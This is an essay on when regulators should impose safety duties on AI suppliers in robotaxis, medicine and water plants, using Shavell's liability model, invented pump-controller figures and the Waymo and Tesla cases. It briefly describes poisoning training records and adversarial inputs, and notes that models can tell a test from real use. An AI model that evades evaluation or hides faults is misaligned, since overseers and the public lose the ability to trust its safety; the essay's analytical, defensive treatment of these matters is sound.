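# When Regulators Should Add Safety and Security Duties for AI in Vehicles, Medicine and Infrastructure

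## What developers already have reason to do, and what a legal duty adds

Artificial intelligence now helps run cars, medical devices, pumps and power plants, all of which can hurt people when they fail. The firms that build it already have reasons to make it work, because they want to sell it and avoid lawsuits. Those reasons are stronger in some industries than in others. A robotaxi company whose cars crash can expect to lose riders, who know its name and can easily switch to a competitor. But if a faulty model in a water plant's controller cuts off a town's supply, the residents will blame the water utility, which they cannot switch away from. Few of them will ever learn who supplied the model, so the supplier may lose very little.

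A regulator therefore has to judge when the law should require a firm to take more care than it would for its own profit. Such a requirement is an *added duty*.

The water-plant example is close to current practice. Such plants depend on *operational technology*, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power lines. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in six allied countries, describes where AI is used in these plants. Some local controllers, the small industrial computers closest to the machinery, already run lightweight models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold the process in a safe state. One level up, models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the staff. Language models mostly run further away, on office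 networks, and the agencies write that they almost certainly should not make safety decisions for a plant.

### Three kinds of failure

*Reliability* is how consistently a system does its job under the conditions it was designed for. *Robustness* is how well it keeps working when conditions or inputs differ from those in its training and testing. *Security* is protection against people who deliberately try to misuse, alter or disable it. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency is now revising, defines the terms similarly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, does too, but it counts resistance to malicious users as part of robustness. Treating everything an adversary does as a matter of security is more useful for deciding who should pay for protection,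 because a firm's reasons to guard against attackers can differ a good deal from its reasons to fix its own mistakes.

A *technical fault* happens without any adversary. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities, from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo said that the incidents there involved no injuries or collisions. It had already issued a recall after cars drove past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Whether this was poor reliability or poor robustness depends on whether the designers included closed lanes in the conditions they built for. The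 distinction matters because a firm can make almost any system look reliable by stating those conditions narrowly enough.

*Data poisoning* happens much earlier, before the product exists. It means planting or altering training data so that the trained model behaves wrongly. For example, a contractor who can edit a pumping station's maintenance records might relabel the readings of failing pumps as normal. A model trained on those records would then raise no alarm when a pump starts to fail. Ordinary testing may miss the problem too, if the test data come from the same records.

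An *outside attack* targets a system already in use. In July 2026 hackers hit water systems in several US states at once. Some utilities told residents to boil their water and switched to manual operation, Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*. In Minnesota alone, the attackers targeted the operational technology of more than 30 systems, according to state officials cited by McLaughlin (2026) in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. Such attacks do not depend on AI, but a model in the controller gives an intruder one more thing to tamper with. It also lets an attacker interfere without breaking in, by using an *adversarial input*, such as an altered sign or a false sensor signal, made to cause an error in a working model. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, describe a well-known study in which researchers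 put a few small stickers on stop signs and advanced vision systems of the day ignored the signs.

Security researchers make the same distinction between corrupting a model's training and fooling the finished model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy that separates poisoning from "evasion", the technical name for attacks by adversarial input. The OECD summarises it in its catalogue of AI policies.

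An accident and an act of sabotage can have the same physical result. In one of Arnold and Toner's invented scenarios, an engineer at a grid operator accidentally releases simulated data showing a huge surplus of electricity. A utility's software responds by shutting down several power plants, and the region loses power. A saboteur could have released the same data on purpose. Checks on incoming data would help in both cases, but only the saboteur would look for a way past them.

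### From the developer to the bystander

The *model developer* trains the model. The *integrator* builds it into a product such as a car, a scanner or a pump controller. The *operator*, such as a taxi company, a hospital or a water utility, runs that product. The *bystander* bears the harm without having chosen the system. Pedestrians and households that lose their water supply are bystanders, and patients usually are too.

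One firm may hold several of these roles, or many firms may share them. Waymo develops its driving software and also operates the taxis, so much of the cost of a bad crash falls on the firm that was best placed to prevent it. A water plant may have an AI manufacturer, a supplier of control equipment, a systems integrator and an outside company that manages the service, and CISA advises owners to agree with all of them on who is responsible for what. Without such an agreement, the cost of a failure may have to pass through several claims to reach the developer. The household can complain to the utility or perhaps sue it, the utility can claim against the integrator if their contract allows, and the integrator can claim against the developer on the same condition. Some of the cost can go unrecovered at each step, and the part that never reaches the developer gives it no reason to take care.

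The developer may also supply many more operators than any one of them knows about. Bengio and colleagues point out that when one general-purpose model powers many applications, a fault in it can spread to all of them. A small utility can see how an outage would affect its own town, but not the total harm across all the operators that use the model.

### The pressures that already exist

Buyers can refuse a product that does not work. CISA encourages plant operators to write contracts that specify exactly what AI a product contains, require the vendor to tell them if it learns that the AI can give improper advice, and preserve their right to switch AI features off. How much this achieves depends on what buyers can see and what they want. Developers know things about their training data and internal test results that outsiders do not. CISA's guidance also includes a fictional business case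 for a model that predicts generator failures, with success measured as 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. Less downtime benefits electricity users, but none of the measures counts the harm a serious failure would cause them.

Developers have reason to protect their reputation because news of a failure can reach people who have not bought yet. This incentive is strongest when the failure is easy to see and the public knows which company is responsible. A driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280, and the video spread widely. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that days after California's decision, the company had left the freeways in every market where it used them, although the order covered only one state.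 Waymo may have wanted to protect its reputation or to act before other regulators did. A company whose model runs inside another company's controller has much less of a public reputation to protect.

Lawsuits can make a firm pay for harm to people who never bought anything from it, which gives them a major advantage over pressure from customers. Economists have worked out when the prospect of paying damages leads firms to take the right amount of care. But the injured person still has to show who caused the harm. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law can cope with general-purpose AI, partly because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and because developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. Some firms are also *judgment-proof*, meaning they could not pay in full for the harm they cause. A start-up with $2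 million in the bank has little more to fear from a $100 million claim than from a $2 million one.

Insurance can make a firm pay each year for a risk that may be far off. An insurer can charge a careless firm more, require tests before offering cover, or refuse to insure it. But insurers have few past losses to use in pricing a new technology's risks. A supplier that expects nobody to sue also has little reason to buy liability cover.

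Competition sometimes weakens these incentives. Bengio and colleagues observe that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. They add that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace to a source. Unlike a car crash, a slow decline in a diagnostic model's accuracy across forty hospitals could cause harm with all three features.

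### What a regulator can add

Legal duties differ in when they take effect. Some apply *ex ante*, before harm occurs, as approvals and standards do. Others apply *ex post*, after it occurs, as lawsuits and penalties do. The main kinds are these:

| Duty | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Approval before sale | The firm needs a regulator's permission before it sells or operates the system. |
| Performance standard | The system must reach a fixed level on a fixed test, such as stopping within a given distance. |
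| Safety case | The firm presents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. |
| Post-market monitoring | The firm tracks the product's performance and failures once it is in use. |
| Incident reporting | The firm tells the regulator about failures and misuse that did harm or could have. |
| Recall powers | The regulator can make the firm repair the product or withdraw it. |
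| Compulsory insurance | The firm must hold cover up to a set amount. |

Several of these already apply to robotaxis. California changed the permit that Waymo needs to operate there. News followed on 30 November 2026 that Waymo was recalling all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A recall obliges a firm to attempt a repair, but someone still has to check the result. When the news came, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was already investigating whether a 2025 software recall had worked, as Chen (2026) describes in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

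CISA and its partners state that their guidance for AI in water plants and power stations is entirely voluntary and does not change existing legal obligations. An operator that ignores it may be unwise, but does not break the law merely by doing so.

### When a duty is worth imposing

The *incentive gap* is the difference between the care a firm chooses and the care that would minimise the total cost of precautions and harm. An added duty makes sense only if this gap exists and the duty costs less than the harm it prevents.

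Suppose a controller has a 1% chance each year of a failure that would cost a town $10 million, and an extra round of testing, at $40,000 a year, would halve that chance. The testing is worth doing because it prevents $50,000 of expected harm a year (half of 1% of $10 million). But if the supplier would bear only a fifth of the town's loss, by whatever route, it would save $10,000 by spending $40,000, so it will not test. A legal duty to test can help in this case. If inspections and paperwork add $5,000, the total cost is $45,000 and the public still comes out ahead. If they add $15,000, the total is $55,000 and the duty does more harm than good, even though the supplier would not test without it. If the supplier would instead bear nine-tenths of the loss, it would save $45,000 by spending $40,000, so it would test anyway and the duty would add only the cost of inspections and paperwork.

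Real cases are harder because nobody knows these numbers well. A duty also causes delay, which can lead to deaths when the new system is safer than the one it replaces. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments regulating general-purpose AI may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for firm evidence.

The answer can also differ between problems in the same product. Plant staff notice false alarms every week and complain to the supplier, which then has good reason to fix them. But they may go years without an attack, and until one happens they have little way to tell whether the supplier prepared for it.

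## Estimating whether the threat of lawsuits buys enough care

The controller's supplier decided whether to pay for the extra round of testing based on how much of the town's loss it would bear. Households that lose their water have no contract with the supplier and buy nothing from it, so their main way to make it bear the loss is to sue. *Tort law* lets injured people claim compensation from those who wrongfully harmed them. The prospect of these claims gives a firm a reason to take care before anyone gets hurt, and a regulator needs to estimate how strong that reason is before adding duties of its own.

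### Four determinants

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules and identified four factors that determine which will control a risk better.

| Determinant | Lawsuits do better when | An added duty does better when |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | the firm understands its own risks better than a regulator could | the regulator knows something important that the firm does not |
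| Ability to pay | the firm could pay in full for the harm | the harm could exceed everything the firm owns |
| Chance of suit | victims know who harmed them and find it worth suing | the harm is hard to trace, slow to appear or thinly spread |
| Administrative cost | accidents are rare, so the courts have little to do | checking that firms comply is cheap |

A firm has less reason to take care when its assets are limited or it is unlikely to be sued. The other two determinants limit what regulation can achieve. A regulator who knows too little will set the wrong standard, and inspections cost money even at firms that would never have had an accident.

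Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, describes a case that lawsuits handle well. A man fells a tree in his backyard and it hits his neighbour's garage. The man knew far more about the tree than any agency could, the neighbour knows whom to sue, and the man can probably pay for the damage. Lung cancer is much harder to handle through lawsuits, because the patient may not know whether the workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes led to it, and the disease may appear long after the exposure. AI failures vary in the same way. A robotaxi hitting a parked car is similar to the tree case, while a diagnostic model that slowly becomes less accurate is closer to the cancer case, because patients may not know that it harmed them.

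### How the model works

Shavell also puts the comparison into algebra. Let *x* be the amount a firm spends on care and *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as spending rises, though by less with each extra dollar. Let *h* be the harm an accident would do. The best level of spending is the one that minimises the total cost of precautions and expected harm:

x + p(x) · h

The firm faces a different sum. It has assets *y*, and victims will sue it with probability *q*. It cannot pay out more than it owns, so it chooses the spending that minimises

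x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) means whichever of the two is smaller. The firm therefore behaves as if an accident did less harm than it really does. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, the two expressions are identical and the firm takes the right amount of care. In every other case it takes too little. Once the potential harm exceeds the firm's assets, still greater harm does not make it any more careful.

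This last point is called the judgment-proof problem, and it affects whether firms enter a business as well as how carefully they run it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility stands to lose only the $100 million. Such firms also have less reason to buy insurance, since much of the premium would cover losses they would not otherwise bear.

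In the model, regulation's weakness is that the regulator must set one standard for all firms, because it knows how harm varies across firms in general but not how much any particular firm could do. The best single standard is the right amount of care for a firm that poses the average harm. Less dangerous firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. These errors shrink as firms become more alike, so regulation does better compared with lawsuits.

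Lawsuits alone are best when victims always sue and firms can pay in full. Each firm then weighs the whole harm and uses its own knowledge to choose how careful to be, which works better than any uniform standard. Regulation alone is best when firms have so little to lose in court that lawsuits would not push any of them beyond the standard. Between these extremes, the best policy uses both.

A safety standard can usually be lower when firms also face lawsuits than when it is the only control. Lowering a standard that is the only control makes every firm less careful. If victims might sue, the more dangerous firms keep spending more on safety than the standard requires. A lower standard then affects only the less dangerous firms, many of which were spending too much.

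### Shavell's own numbers

In Shavell's worked example, a party that spends x dollars on care has an accident with probability e^(−0.1x), so each extra $10 cuts the probability by about 63%. The harm a party would do is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000. The least dangerous party should spend about $69 on care and the most dangerous about $92. The best uniform standard is $86.12, which is the right amount for a party that would do the average harm of $55,000.

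He then varies the parties' assets and the chance of a lawsuit. The table lists his standards, along with average costs calculated from his formulas. These costs include both precautions and expected harm.

| Assets and chance of suit | Average cost, lawsuits alone | Average cost, $86.12 standard alone | Best standard alongside lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $95 | $96 | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $96 | $96 | $76 |
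| $60,000 and 50% | $99 | $96 | $86.12 |

When parties have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, lawsuits induce most of the care, and the $70 standard changes the behaviour only of parties that would do less than about $13,000 of harm. When assets are $60,000 and the chance of suit is 50%, lawsuits alone would not lead anyone to spend more than about $80, so the standard binds everybody and lawsuits add nothing. Shavell counts the middle case as one where lawsuits work better, but under his formulas the two methods differ by no more than ten cents.

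The differences are so small that administrative costs, which the model leaves out, can determine which policy is cheapest. In the first case, adding the $70 standard to lawsuits lowers the average cost by less than a cent per party, so almost any inspection would cost more than it saved. Lawsuits cost nothing to run until an accident happens. Shavell supposes that each accident costs the legal system $200 to handle and that about 3 parties in 10,000 have one, which comes to 6 cents per party (his paper prints 18 cents, apparently a multiplication error). A regulator could hardly check a party's compliance for 6 cents, although Shavell notes that random checks might save a good deal.

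In an extension of the example, the regulator knows something the parties do not. Part of the harm, from $0 to $90,000, depends on circumstances that only the party knows. The rest is the same for everyone, and only the regulator knows whether it is $0, $10,000 or $20,000. The three amounts are equally likely, so the parties expect $10,000. When parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard alongside lawsuits is $70 if the shared amount is $10,000 and $81 if it is $20,000. If it is $0, the best standard is zero, because the parties are already taking too much care. An agency that receives failure reports from hundreds of AI operators could be in this position, since it may see a pattern that no single supplier can.

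### An AI case with invented numbers

Suppose a supplier sells an AI model that runs pump controllers across a region. The figures here are invented, are in millions of dollars and cover the product's whole life. If the supplier spends *x* on safety, the probability of a serious failure is

p(x) = 0.1 · e^(−0.5x)

If the supplier spends nothing on care, the probability of a failure is 10%, and each extra million it spends cuts that probability by about 39%. A failure would cause 200 million in harm. The supplier has assets of 80 million, and there is an even chance that victims will trace a failure to it and sue successfully.

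The supplier therefore acts as if a failure would cause 40 of harm (half of 80), a fifth of the real figure. It minimises x + 4e^(−0.5x), so it stops spending when another dollar on safety would save only a dollar in expected damages. That point is where 2e^(−0.5x) = 1, so x = 2 ln 2, or about 1.4. The probability of failure is then 5% and the expected harm is 10.

The best level of spending minimises x + 20e^(−0.5x), which counts the full harm of 200. The condition becomes 10e^(−0.5x) = 1, so x = 2 ln 10, or about 4.6. The probability of failure falls to 1% and the expected harm to 2. The total cost falls by about 4.8, from 11.4 to 6.6. The supplier will not spend this much by itself, because the extra 3.2 would reduce its own expected damages by only 1.6.

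A duty to take this much care is worth imposing only if it costs less than 4.8 to administer, including the inspectors, the paperwork and any delay. The regulator does not have to get the level exactly right. Before administrative costs, requiring spending of 3 would still save 3.9, and requiring 8 would save 3.0. The saving falls to zero at about 11.3, and a stricter duty would be worse than none.

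Better lawsuits would also reduce the need for a duty:

| Situation | Harm the supplier acts on | Spending on care | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 40 | 1.4 | 10 | 11.4 |
| Victims always sue successfully | 80 | 2.8 | 5 | 7.8 |
| Supplier can pay in full | 100 | 3.2 | 4 | 7.2 |
| Both | 200 | 4.6 | 2 | 6.6 |

If victims always sued successfully, a perfect duty would save only another 1.2. If the supplier could pay in full, perhaps because the law required it to carry insurance, the duty would save 0.6.

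The example so far has assumed *strict liability*, under which the supplier pays whenever its product causes harm. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell shows that limited assets are less of a problem under negligence, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose courts regard spending of 4.6 on precautions as reasonable. If victims always sued, carelessness would cost the supplier at least 4.8 in precautions and expected damages, so it would spend the 4.6, even though it could never pay for the full harm. If victims sued only half the time, carelessness would cost only 3.4, and the supplier would stay careless.

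### Proving a case against an opaque model

The even chance of a successful suit reflects several obstacles. A person suing for negligence must prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Suppose a developer skips a round of testing and its model later gives a patient dangerous advice. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), explains that the patient must prove both that the developer skipped the tests and that running them would have made a difference, for example by leading the developer to add a safeguard. The second point can be difficult to prove when nobody can trace how the model arrived at its answer.

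Legal scholars disagree about how serious this problem is. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin argued that suits over highly automated vehicles would become long and costly disputes about obscure engineering failures. Ramakrishnan thinks such worries are "probably overblown" for self-driving cars and other specialised systems. In ordinary car cases, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the product and the overall fatality rate. They can do the same for a self-driving car without understanding its software, just as they judge human error without understanding the brain.

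Courts also relax the rules when requiring strict proof would shut out a whole class of deserving victims. If a manufacturer failed to give a warning, for example, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded it. A visible malfunction can count as evidence that a product was defective. In a case that didn't involve AI, a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford after a modified Mustang exploded, and left the state's presumption of a defect in place (Rabb, 2026, *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*). The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also lets courts presume a defect in some cases.

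These doctrines help only people who know that an AI system may have harmed them. If someone poisons the training data of a model that should warn of failing pumps, a pump's breakdown will look like ordinary wear. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a criminal uses AI to steal bank passwords and the victim may never learn that AI was involved. In medicine, federal law bars some suits over approved devices even when the cause of the harm is clear.

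Small losses spread over many people are another problem, because few of those people will sue alone. A class action lets them combine their claims, but only if the claims have enough in common. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a US appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla customers in California bring class claims about the company's self-driving promises. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* says the court found no proof that all the customers had seen the same statement. They were complaining about what they had bought, not about injuries, but households with small losses from water failures at different plants could have the same trouble finding common proof.

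The developer holds most of the evidence. Victims can use the courts to demand documents, but they also need experts to interpret them. Ramakrishnan observes that many outside experts on the most advanced models used to work for the developers, may still own shares in those companies, and depend on them for access to the models.

The threat of a lawsuit can even discourage a developer from finding out about a danger. Test results help its defence if they show diligence, but they can also prove that it knew of the risk, which may lead to extra damages. The algebra omits this effect because it assumes that the developer already knows its risks. Where the effect is strong, a duty to test and report makes the developer look for dangers, which larger damages cannot do.

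Contracts can limit what a developer pays even when the proof is good. A software licence might cap claims at $500,000. A household that never signed the licence can claim more, but it will usually sue the utility instead. If the utility pays $10 million and can recover only $500,000, the developer bears a twentieth of the loss. The cap then replaces *y* in the formula, however rich the developer is.

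### The Tesla verdict

A lawsuit in Florida shows how much a developer can lose despite these obstacles. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to stay attentive. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

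The total of $243 million is almost twice the $129 million at which the jury valued the harm. By Shavell's formula, damages larger than the harm can make up for victims who never sue. If only half of victims sue, damages of twice the harm give a firm that can afford them the full incentive to take care. Federal vehicle-safety law caps civil penalties for a related series of violations at $105 million, less than half of what the jury made Tesla pay.

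In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict (Jenkins, 2026, *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the case page of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla. The award could still shrink because Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. The Chamber argues that the limit is three times Tesla's own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million.

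The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups also want the court to reject the verdict altogether. Their *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) discusses the features that the victims' lawyers said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot in places like the crash site, cameras to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. According to the brief, none of these was standard in 2019, and the braking feature might have stopped cars for hazards that did not exist. The groups warn that juries judge old designs with hindsight, and that Tesla could have reduced its legal exposure by offering no driver assistance at all.

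The brief is advocacy, but its point about hindsight is consistent with the model. Firms that courts hold liable for more harm than they cause will take too much care or withdraw useful products. The brief proposes that engineers and safety regulators oversee reasonable design choices. This argument against large jury awards depends on having regulators who carry out that oversight.

Tesla had refused to settle the Florida case for $60 million. Within weeks of the verdict, it settled two suits over fatal crashes in California, as Carrier Management (2025) reported. By June 2026, the trade site Electrek had counted six known settlements since the verdict, all concerning crashes that involved Autopilot or the more advanced Full Self-Driving. These settlements suggest that Tesla now sees trials as riskier, but they do not show whether it made its cars safer. Because the terms are confidential,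 other manufacturers and victims can learn little from them.

The case favoured the victims in some ways, since they knew the make of the car, one of them survived, and Tesla can pay. Even so, their lawyers had difficulty with the evidence. Tesla said that it had made a mistake and honestly had not thought the material was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. The victims could not count on winning either, because a jury had sided with Tesla in 2023 in the first trial over a death blamed on Autopilot (Fortune, 2023). The same article lists the Florida suit as filed in May 2021, and more than seven years after the crash, the outcome is still open. A supplier that updates its model every few months may have replaced the faulty version many times before a court rules on what reasonable care required.

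### The case for leaving it to the courts

Some scholars think tort law can handle AI without much help. It already applies to every developer, without a new statute. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts judge each case after the event, so nobody has to predict how the technology will develop. Courts in fifty states may also be harder for an industry to influence than a single agency. Liability can make firms do more than regulations require, because compliance does not usually protect them from a negligence claim. Courts also treat a failure to follow industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. CISA's voluntary guidance for AI in water plants and power stations could therefore count against a utility that ignored it.

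The same article lists serious limits of tort law. A final judgment can take years or even decades, and most claims settle before a court can say anything new about the law. The article concludes that tort law should support regulation and cannot replace it.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would give lawsuits the central role and make developers of advanced AI strictly liable. He argues that negligence is too weak where a model fails in ways that scientists cannot yet predict, because a court cannot name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find it careless to release such a model. He prefers negligence partly because it takes account of a model's benefits to the public, and partly because it gives a firm facing bankruptcy a better reason to take care.

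In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with assets of $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costing $10 million reduces the risk of that harm from 2% to 1%, one costing $50 million reduces it to 0.5%, and one costing $200 million reduces it to 0.1%. The most expensive programme is clearly the best, because it costs $150 million more than the middle one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. Ramakrishnan says that negligence law gives the developer a significant incentive to choose either of the better programmes. On these figures, though, the basic programme has an expected cost to the developer of at most $60 million, including a 1% chance of losing its $5 billion. The developer might therefore pay $50 million to be safe from lawsuits, but not $200 million.

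Ramakrishnan argued in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature. He has since changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging, and he now calls for regulation before harm occurs. His main reasons are that lawsuits discourage developers from investigating risks and that no developer could pay for the largest harms. Both reasons concern the most advanced general-purpose models, so they apply more directly to a model embedded in hundreds of plants than to software that drives one company's cars.

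He also describes how legislatures could make lawsuits more effective, such as by adding extra damages against a developer that failed to look for a harm or to disclose it. Such a reform would complement an added duty but also reduce its value. In the invented pump case, if the reform made successful suits certain, the most that a duty could save would fall from $4.8 million to $1.2 million. A duty that cost $2 million to administer would be worth having before the reform but not after it.

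## Checking whether buyers, insurers and reputation make up the difference

The supplier in the invented pump case acted on a fifth of the harm because the calculation counted only lawsuits. Suppose a failure would also make it lose customers, and with them $60 million in future profit. The supplier would then act as if a failure did $100 million of harm instead of $40 million, and would spend $3.2 million on safety instead of $1.4 million. The most that a duty could save would fall from $4.8 million to $0.6 million, and inspections alone might cost more than that.

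### Why markets might be enough

People who know that a product could injure them will pay more for a safer one. On this basis, Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, have argued that market forces can partly or wholly replace product liability (described in Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Companies that buy AI should do better than ordinary consumers, since they can hire engineers to test it and lawyers to negotiate the terms.

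Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a newsletter essay, describes a system in which AI agents acting for the supplier and the customer would negotiate who pays for which failures. In return, the supplier would get protection from lawsuits. The supplier might cover a florist's losses much more generously than a hospital's, and customers could tell from the terms how risky the supplier thought their use was.

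Developers have also taken some precautions that the law doesn't require. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues report that most such risk management is still voluntary.

The essay accepts that its system would need minimum transparency rules so customers could judge what they were buying. It also says that contracts alone would probably not deal with catastrophes. Contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but a supplier and a utility have little reason to be generous to households outside the negotiation. A reader's reply to the essay similarly says that the main dispute about liability concerns injured people who have no contract with the developer.

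### How customers can pay for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency would pay for such an accident through a damaged reputation or a regulator's penalty. The provider would pay nothing directly. Events happen in this order:

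1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to do for its own purposes.
4. The firms compete for customers.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the provider trains on, and *k* is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data are less useful for the firm's particular task. A larger β means accidents fall faster as data accumulate. The firm can reduce the second term, which depends on how costly accidents are to it (*b*), but safety training cannot remove *a*.

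Each firm adds data until another dollar spent would save it only a dollar, which sets its target for the total, k + n^ρ. If the target is 10, the firm adds 6 when the provider has supplied the equivalent of 4, and nothing when the provider has supplied 12. In both cases the provider's work makes the model more valuable to the firm, and the provider can bargain for part of that value in its fee. The provider therefore has a reason to make its model safer even if nobody can sue it and the public has never heard of it.

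Competition gives firms a further reason to invest in safety. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Those sales benefit the firm but not the industry as a whole, so each firm spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. That may still be too little to maximise "market welfare", which Tsoy calculates as the industry's profit plus what consumers gain from their purchases. By Tsoy's formulas, two competing firms always do less safety work of their own than would maximise market welfare. Ten firms do more than the welfare-maximising amount if their products are above about 0.42 on a similarity scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

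Adding competitors can also reduce safety, because each firm then sells less and benefits less from its safety spending. If β is 1 and the products are halfway along that scale, going from two firms to ten lowers each firm's target by a third. Total investment can rise again with enough firms, because the provider's work helps all of them and the provider collects a fee from each.

The provider may still do too little safety work. Suppose that an extra $6 million of work by the provider would save each of ten firms $1 million, for a net gain to the industry of $4 million. If the provider can bargain for only half of the firms' savings, it would receive $5 million, so it does not do the work. The firms would be better off paying it more, but each negotiates separately. As long as the firms do the missing work themselves, the industry wastes money but the product is no less safe. If they rely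 entirely on the provider, any shortfall means more accidents.

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for either the provider or the firms never lowers total safety investment. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, weak rules could lower it. Tsoy warns that a very strict minimum could drive the provider out of the market.

Market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, which Tsoy adds only in an appendix. The model omits bystanders, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The argument about competition does not apply to a water utility whose customers cannot leave. Because the travel agencies act partly out of fear of a regulator's penalties, the model cannot show that they would buy as much safety without one.

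### Safety that buyers cannot see

Tsoy's firms know how safe the model is when they agree on the fee, but real buyers often do not. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof described what can happen when sellers know more about a product's faults than buyers do, with used cars as his example.

Suppose half of the pump controllers on sale are safe. A safe one costs $90,000 to make and is worth $110,000 to a utility. An unsafe one costs $50,000 and is worth $60,000. A utility that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $85,000. Makers of safe controllers would lose $5,000 on each sale, so they leave the market or stop taking extra care. Utilities then expect every controller to be unsafe and pay no more than $60,000. They would have paid the full cost of a safe controller, but no supplier could prove that its controllers were safe.

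Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and licensing can help. A guarantee is convincing because it costs the maker of a safe product less than the maker of an unsafe one. But it is worth no more than the supplier can pay, and a software licence that caps claims at $500,000 gives the buyer little reassurance. Bengio and colleagues find that more general-purpose models can now tell a test from real use, so testing them helps less than it used to.

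Buyers learn about frequent faults by using a product, so the easiest way for a supplier to save money without losing sales is to neglect rare failures and attacks.

### What insurers can correct

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to find out what the buyer cannot and to press the firm to take more care. But a firm also has less reason to prevent losses that its insurer will pay for, a problem known as *moral hazard*. Trout asks when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. He works for a company that insures AI but says it did not fund the research.

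| Why firms take too little care | What an insurer can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| They could not pay for all the harm | Charge for the risk in advance through premiums | Such firms have little reason to buy cover unless the law requires it |
| Buyers cannot judge safety | Certify the product and back the judgement with its own money | The insurer must be able to judge safety itself |
| Rivals can copy expensive safety research | Pay for research that helps all its customers | Competing insurers can benefit without paying |
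| One firm's accident harms the whole industry's reputation | Inspect every firm it covers and set common rules | Firms may not join until after a disaster |
| Managers neglect rare disasters | Model them and include them in the price | Insurers often exclude them |
| Firms are racing for market share or close to bankruptcy | Insist on a minimum level of care | It has little reason to push care up to the best level |

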